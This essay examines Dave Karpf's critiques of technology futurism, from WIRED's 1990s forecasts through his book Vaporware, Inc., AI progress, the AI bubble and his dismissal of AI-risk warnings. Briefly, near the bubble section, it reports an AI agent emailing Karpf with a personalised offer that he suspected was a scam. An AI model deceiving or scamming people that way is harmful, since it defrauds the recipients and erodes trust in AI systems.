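Leyden revisited the forecast in a 2022 essay, "The Great Progression", and concluded that the broad story had come true. The number of people online had grown from 25 million to 4 billion. China's economy had grown from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and 800 million of its people had left extreme poverty. He admitted that the article had been too hopeful about climate change and Mars. He wrote that all ten spoilers had happened in some form but had not stopped the boom. Schwartz hadn't changed his mind either, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022). But Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, called the article's central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy".

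Karpf's reply starts from the writer Dan Davies's remark that people who don't make predictions will never know what to be surprised by. Karpf adds that people who adjust their old predictions until they look correct will never learn anything. He thinks a "scenario" of this kind is a prediction with an excuse built in. Leyden can't score the 1997 article as a success if he also defends it by saying, as the article did, that a scenario is only one possible future.

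Leyden's figures deserve more of an answer than Karpf gives them. The fall in Chinese poverty is one of the best things to have happened in those years, and an optimist in 1997 was more likely to expect it than a pessimist. Still, the article promised prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. Leyden treats the predictions that came true as the main story and the rest as details, and it is hard to imagine an outcome that would have made him say he was wrong. In the same essay he declared that American politics had tipped towards progressives and that the Reagan–Trump era was over, but Trump won the presidency again two years later.

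### What old forecasts can prove

Karpf relies heavily on one magazine, WIRED, which was unusual in the years that supply his most striking examples. He writes in *On WIRED magazine's startup phase* that it had more than 100,000 subscribers within a year but never made a profit under its founding editor, Louis Rossetto, who spent the money on websites and other ventures. Rossetto's two attempts to sell shares to the public in 1996 both failed. The next year, WIRED published "The Long Boom" and "Push!", a manifesto telling readers to kiss their browsers goodbye. Karpf wonders whether the magazine's belligerent tone in 1997 came from technology culture or from an editor who was losing control of his company.

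WIRED also had conflicts of interest. In 1994 it ran an admiring feature on the Global Business Network, a consultancy, without telling readers that the firm had invested in the magazine. Schwartz, the co-author of The Long Boom, was the firm's founder and chairman.

Karpf answers that he is using WIRED to study the biases of the wider technology culture. He has some evidence that it was typical. After Rossetto was forced out, about 90 per cent of the editorial and creative staff stayed, and competitors such as Red Herring and The Industry Standard appeared with the same kind of story. Since 2018 he has also spent a year reading 60 or 70 books on the history of technology, and in 2023 he set out to finish a slower second reading of the archive. The books help more with this objection than the second reading does, because rereading WIRED can't show what other magazines were publishing.

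His choice of articles is another weakness. He picked them for how well they captured the magazine's mood, which is a reasonable way to plan a course but can't show how often forecasts came true. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked the forecasts that were old enough to judge, which makes it harder to pick only the embarrassing ones. Karpf's reading is better at showing why a forecast seemed sensible at the time, because he can draw on the surrounding articles, adverts and product reviews.

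Todd Lappin, an editor at WIRED in its early years, thinks Karpf has misread the magazine. In a comment on Karpf's essay, he wrote that critics had always exaggerated WIRED's optimism. He said the magazine aimed to herald a technology that would transform politics, the economy and culture, and that nobody claimed to know exactly where it would lead. In his view, even "Push!" and The Long Boom, which had made him cringe at the time, had turned out generally correct. He added that worriers like Karpf were a familiar type and had reached a dead end.

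Karpf replied that he was surely missing some context, such as the arguments of the time on The WELL, an early online community. But he pointed out that Rossetto, the executive editor Kevin Kelly and the writer Stewart Brand had all called optimism both a strategy and objectively correct. Karpf's point is supported by a 1994 New York Times interview, preserved by Elon University, in which Rossetto said the magazine was trying to suggest that "the future is friendly". Karpf also defended worrying, saying it makes people think about what rules a government should write. Lappin is right that the internet changed almost everything, but that forecast was so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong.

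The hardest problem for Karpf is that past failures don't show that the next forecast will fail. Suppose WIRED promoted twenty technologies and one turned out to be as important as the web. A critic who dismissed all twenty would be right nineteen times but would miss the only one that mattered much. Pessimists have been wrong too. In 1995 Kelly bet the anti-technology writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that civilisation would not collapse by 2020, and the judge they had chosen narrowly ruled for Kelly.

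Karpf mostly accepts this. He told Hendrix that in ten years he might look like an idiot for making fun of virtual reality. He argues that companies with a long record of missed promises should have to show what their products can do now. That is a fair demand of anyone asking for money or for freedom from regulation, but it is less useful for deciding what to prepare for. His own 2012 forecast went wrong because he assumed that nearly twenty years of rapid change would continue, and someone who looks at the slower decade that followed could make the same mistake by assuming that change will stay slow. In a comment on *Bullet Points*, a reader with forty years in the software industry worried that people who had rightly learned to discount the hype about AI would fail to notice when the technology caught up with it.

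## From the history of futurism to writing about AI

By 2021 Karpf had more material on old technology forecasts than he knew how to turn into a book. He says he began his newsletter, *The Future, Now and Then*, because he was stuck and because trying to write about a subject is the best way to find out what you know about it. He had also hoped for a quieter topic after Trump's election overtook his second book just before it came out, and he told Riley that he wanted to study history "because history doesn't change".

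One possible book was a critique of professional futurists, the writers and consultants who made a living from forecasts after Alvin and Heidi Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970). That industry has largely disappeared because technology billionaires now make the forecasts themselves. Karpf joked to Riley that a book about its faults might have 17 readers, a problem that one of the billionaires solved for him in October 2023.

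### The reply to Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen made his first millions in the 1990s with the Netscape web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" runs to about 5,000 words. Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism that begins "We are being lied to" and ends with a list of enemies. They include sustainable development goals, tech ethics, risk management and "trust and safety", technology companies' term for dealing with fraud and abuse.

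*Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (Karpf, 2023) answered Andreessen within days. Karpf had seen the same argument in early issues of WIRED, whose founder also blamed pessimists for holding back progress. He says the optimists of the 1990s had some excuse, since the Cold War had just ended and the commercial internet was too new to judge by its results, but Andreessen had thirty years of results to look at. Karpf calls Andreessen's optimism a shield, a way of asking the public to judge investors by their ambitions instead of their record. That record included several years of promoting cryptocurrency ventures in which, Karpf says, small investors had lost their life savings.

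Much of Karpf's reply is about Andreessen's character, but it is better on the speed of technology. Andreessen's manifesto treats technology as something that society can only accelerate or slow down. He warns that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths a form of murder if they could have been prevented by AI that nobody was allowed to build. Karpf answers that people can also change technology's direction. AI will develop differently if the biggest profits are in weapons than if they are in laboratory science. A government could pay for more chip factories while also protecting copyright and patients' privacy and assessing the risk that AI poses to human survival, which Karpf described in passing as "low probability".

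He calls this outlook technological pragmatism, an idea he takes from the communication scholar James Carey. A pragmatist asks what a technology can do now, which interests will shape its use, and who can change the outcome. Karpf prefers to think about the near future because people can plan for it. That is sensible for most technologies, but when a technology improves quickly, the systems a planner studies may be obsolete before the plan takes effect. Karpf himself described this difficulty in 2012 as internet time.

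The manifesto also told Karpf why his book mattered. He had worried that nobody would care about the mistaken prophets of 1994, and now one of the most powerful investors in the world was repeating them. He told Riley that the book had to become a rejoinder, with the old magazines as "receipts". It found a publisher in April 2024, when Karpf was calling it "Why the Future Never Arrives", and Norton is bringing it out as *Vaporware, Inc.*

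### How a promise about the future makes money

The book's central idea is futurity, which Karpf defines as "the ambient collective sense of what comes next". He had been using the word in the newsletter since at least January 2024. Technology companies try to shape this sense, and he thinks they gain three things when they succeed.

Exciting announcements first of all help AI companies attract investment. In May 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was buying a hardware start-up run by Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone, for $6.5 billion in stock. Karpf pointed out that OpenAI already owned 23 per cent of the start-up, which still had no prototype after two years of work. He attributes the announcement to OpenAI's need for cash. The company spends far more than it earns, so its engineers can keep working only while investors keep paying. Most investors can't judge the engineering,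 and instead guess what other investors will find exciting. John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest that works the same way, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. A steady supply of exciting news keeps investors confident, and Karpf thinks it matters more that the news comes regularly than what it says.

Karpf dates this arrangement to the late 1990s. Successful futurists of the Tofflers' generation sold books and lectures and flew first class. Then the futurist George Gilder began recommending shares in a newsletter, and his picks moved prices. A company could now make a lot of money by telling the kind of story Gilder liked. In *Make Shift*, Watters (2026) quotes Karpf's conclusion that all technology companies have become, to varying degrees, "speculative finance companies".

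The companies also gain freedom from regulation. Legislators have a reason to wait if something much better is about to arrive, because a rule written today might delay it. The publisher's description of *Vaporware, Inc* on NetGalley summarises thirty years of this as a promise of dramatic innovation on condition that the public, journalists and regulators keep out of the way.

Finally, a promised future makes present harm look temporary. Karpf told Hendrix in 2022 that the industry had started talking about the future again because it was tired of being blamed for the present. One example comes from *More Everything Forever* by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, which Karpf reviewed in May 2025. In *Book Review*, Karpf quotes Becker on a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a powerful enough superintelligence would have no great difficulty with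 climate change. Anyone who believes this can treat the emissions from OpenAI's data centres as a step towards solving climate change.

All this explains very well why the public hears so many optimistic forecasts, but it doesn't help much in telling which are false. A company that is about to build something extraordinary needs money, time and patient regulators just as much as a company that is bluffing, and will tell much the same story to get them. Karpf accepts this in the case of OpenAI, which he thinks might build the next generation of computing or might collapse. The title *Vaporware, Inc.* suggests the stronger claim that the products don't arrive, which the theory of futurity can't establish.

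### Early reviews

The first reviews are favourable. In a post asking readers to preorder the book, Karpf quotes Kirkus Reviews, which called it an "unsparing critique" and found its warning about Silicon Valley's motives convincing, and Publishers Weekly, which called it "an urgent reality check". Watters, who writes about education technology, gives a fuller account. She enjoyed the jokes and applies futurity to schools, where teachers were told, in a slideshow that began circulating in 2006, that they were preparing pupils for jobs that did not yet exist. She thinks the message helped to sell schools a lot of gadgets. But she was already a critic of the industry, and nobody with a strong reason to disagree with the book has reviewed it yet.

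The publisher has collected endorsements as advertising. The endorsers include Becker and the technology journalist Brian Merchant, and Karpf had warmly praised both writers' books in the newsletter. Tim O'Reilly's endorsement is more interesting because he runs a technology publishing company. He compares venture capitalists to Hollywood studios, with entrepreneurs auditioning for a part in the next blockbuster.

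### Four years of statements about AI

In June 2022 Karpf told Hendrix that Silicon Valley was promoting three visions of the future: the metaverse, an economy run on cryptocurrency, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He thought AI had the best claim to real breakthroughs, but he said that it had passed some benchmarks while the science stayed "fundamentally the same". He considered OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 a fun toy that wasted a lot of energy. He wished the industry would pursue a fourth vision, of an internet that helped people adapt to a changing climate.

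He ranked the three correctly before ChatGPT came out. His remark about the science holds up less well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, lists what happened next: AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, helped to write new proofs in 2025, and then found previously unknown flaws in software. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and has an incentive to make the list sound impressive, but the results are real. Most came from larger and better-trained successors to the language models Karpf was discussing. So Karpf may have been roughly right that the underlying science was the same, but wrong to conclude that nothing important was happening.

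For some time afterwards, he kept treating AI as an improvement to existing software. The subtitle of his predictions for 2024 mentions "an upgrade to existing machine learning". In August 2025, a month after the gold-medal result, Karpf titled a post "GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism".

Karpf (2026) makes his most careful statement in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, published on 8 September 2026. He says that AI is not vaporware but that "the A.I. future" absolutely is. He complains that the industry uses one label for spam filters, the newest chatbots and machines that don't exist yet, so the usefulness of spam filters makes the nonexistent machines seem inevitable. A New York Times writer who tried to live without AI for 48 hours found it nearly impossible, because he counted the software that runs the electricity grid as AI. Karpf asks how many people would even notice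 if Claude, ChatGPT and Grok went down for two days.

Karpf says in the same post that programmers would. He doesn't write code, but programmers he respects find the new tools very useful, and he sees no point in arguing with them. Someone had just used Claude to build an elaborate website as a joke, and another user guessed that it would otherwise have taken more than a hundred hours. Karpf calls the change in coding "interesting, but bounded".

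On the same day, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute is over credit for the proof, which is still evidence that AI's new abilities extend beyond coding.

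In his November interview with Riley, Karpf admitted that AI kept passing benchmarks that would have surprised him a year or two earlier, but said the industry's stories about the future were "still obviously false". "Obviously" is too strong, since he had just described AI repeatedly doing better than he expected.

It also lumps together forecasts that have fared very differently. The forecast that AI would soon do original work at the highest level of an intellectual field has come true in mathematics, so it can no longer be called vaporware. Altman's forecast about the climate is no closer to coming true, because a proof about fluids doesn't get power stations built or funded by legislatures. The proof also doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that AI is making ordinary life online worse. The day before his September post, an AI agent calling itself Hajin had emailed him, quoted one of his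 old articles and offered to make a video clip for $20, payable by card. He suspected a scam and thought the message was personal enough to work on plenty of other people.

### The bubble

Karpf's criticism of AI has gradually moved from the technology to the money. By November 2026 he was telling Riley that AI had real substance but the industry was in a financial bubble. He claimed that SpaceX's valuation made sense only if AI became 90 per cent of the world economy and SpaceX became 90 per cent of AI, and that Anthropic's planned share offering depended on the same logic. He expects a crash somewhere between the 2008 financial crisis and "1927" (presumably 1929) in severity.

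The percentages are a joke, but the arithmetic behind them is wrong. If investors value a company at $2 trillion and are content to pay twenty times its annual profit, it has to earn $100 billion a year, which is about a tenth of one per cent of world output. A company that is still losing money may never earn that much, but that profit would still be far less than 81 per cent of the economy.

Investors' nervousness is better evidence for his view. Two weeks before the interview, Google's parent company Alphabet lost about $500 billion in value in a few hours, the worst day in its history, according to AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026). AI For Humans agreed that companies had overinvested in AI but thought this was a good thing. One bad week doesn't show who is right, and Karpf doesn't say by when he expects the crash.

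He supports his forecast with the dot-com crash, when telecoms companies had built far more broadband than anyone needed. The comparison is good, but it counts against his claim about vaporware. Investors lost fortunes in 2000 because they had paid too much too early, but over the next ten years people came to use the extra capacity, and much of what the optimists had predicted about the internet came true. An AI crash would prove Karpf right about the finances but would provide very little evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

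### AI doom and the Rationalists

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to warn that AI might destroy humanity. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the people who give such warnings are sincere, while many critics of the industry dismiss the warnings as marketing. He thinks the warnings do work as marketing, and he doubts the judgement of the people who give them. He writes that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, the network of writers and researchers that formed around blogs such as LessWrong. He compares the Rationalists' place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood and agrees with the writer Cal Newport that the community is essentially a cult. He says its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

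Many people outside the community have reached similar conclusions. If they hadn't, it would be fair to discount the community's views, because a hundred people who got a belief from the same few blogs are closer to one independent source than to a hundred.

Alexander (2026) collects the evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Scott Alexander is one of the best-known Rationalist writers, so Karpf would presumably discount his opinions, but readers can check his facts. He mainly argues against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. Karpf doesn't hold that theory, and some of Alexander's evidence only proves what Karpf already grants. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign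 an agreement not to criticise it.

The rest does bear on Karpf. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both begun warning the public. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. Still, nobody could plausibly say that either man got his ideas about neural networks from LessWrong. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried.

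None of this shows that the danger is real. People who are good at building AI have no special record of predicting its effects on society, and a survey answer of 10 per cent is a guess. But Karpf's argument depends on a mistaken claim about who believes in the danger.

His review of Becker's book suggests why he is so dismissive. Becker attacks longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Some longtermists conclude that a minuscule chance of saving 10<sup>52</sup> future people is worth more than saving a billion people today. Karpf agrees with Becker that the probabilities in such arguments are "completely made up", which is a serious objection when a conclusion depends on multiplying a tiny guess by an astronomical number. The objection has much less force against the researchers in the survey, because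 if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 10 per cent, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to worry.

Karpf's view of the companies is better supported. He predicts that their leaders will drop any promise of restraint as soon as it becomes inconvenient, because each has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first. A story in Alexander's essay supports him. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

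Karpf is less fair when he says that Rationalists want the industry to regulate itself. Some do prefer agreements among the laboratories. But in a 2023 Time article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called for governments to shut down all large training runs under international agreements, which goes much further than anything Karpf has proposed.

Karpf would like governments to regulate AI too, and says he would be pressing for it if Kamala Harris were president. He does not trust the Trump administration to do it, and he expects the civil service to need a long time to recover from Trump's cuts. In the meantime he wants to slow the industry by fighting the construction of data centres, and he hopes a financial crash will weaken the companies that dominate it. He wants to slow it because he fears that companies will make everything else worse in a rush towards a future that never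 comes, not because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone.

In 2023 Karpf mocked Andreessen for treating technology as a dial that people can only turn up or down, but he now wants to turn the dial down. His practical reason is to give a later government time to rebuild, but he doesn't say how much delay local campaigns could win or what would stop companies from building elsewhere. A crash might also help the wrong firms, since Alphabet could survive on its advertising income and buy what was left of its rivals. Karpf thinks the big platforms came to dominate the internet in the 2010s in the same way.
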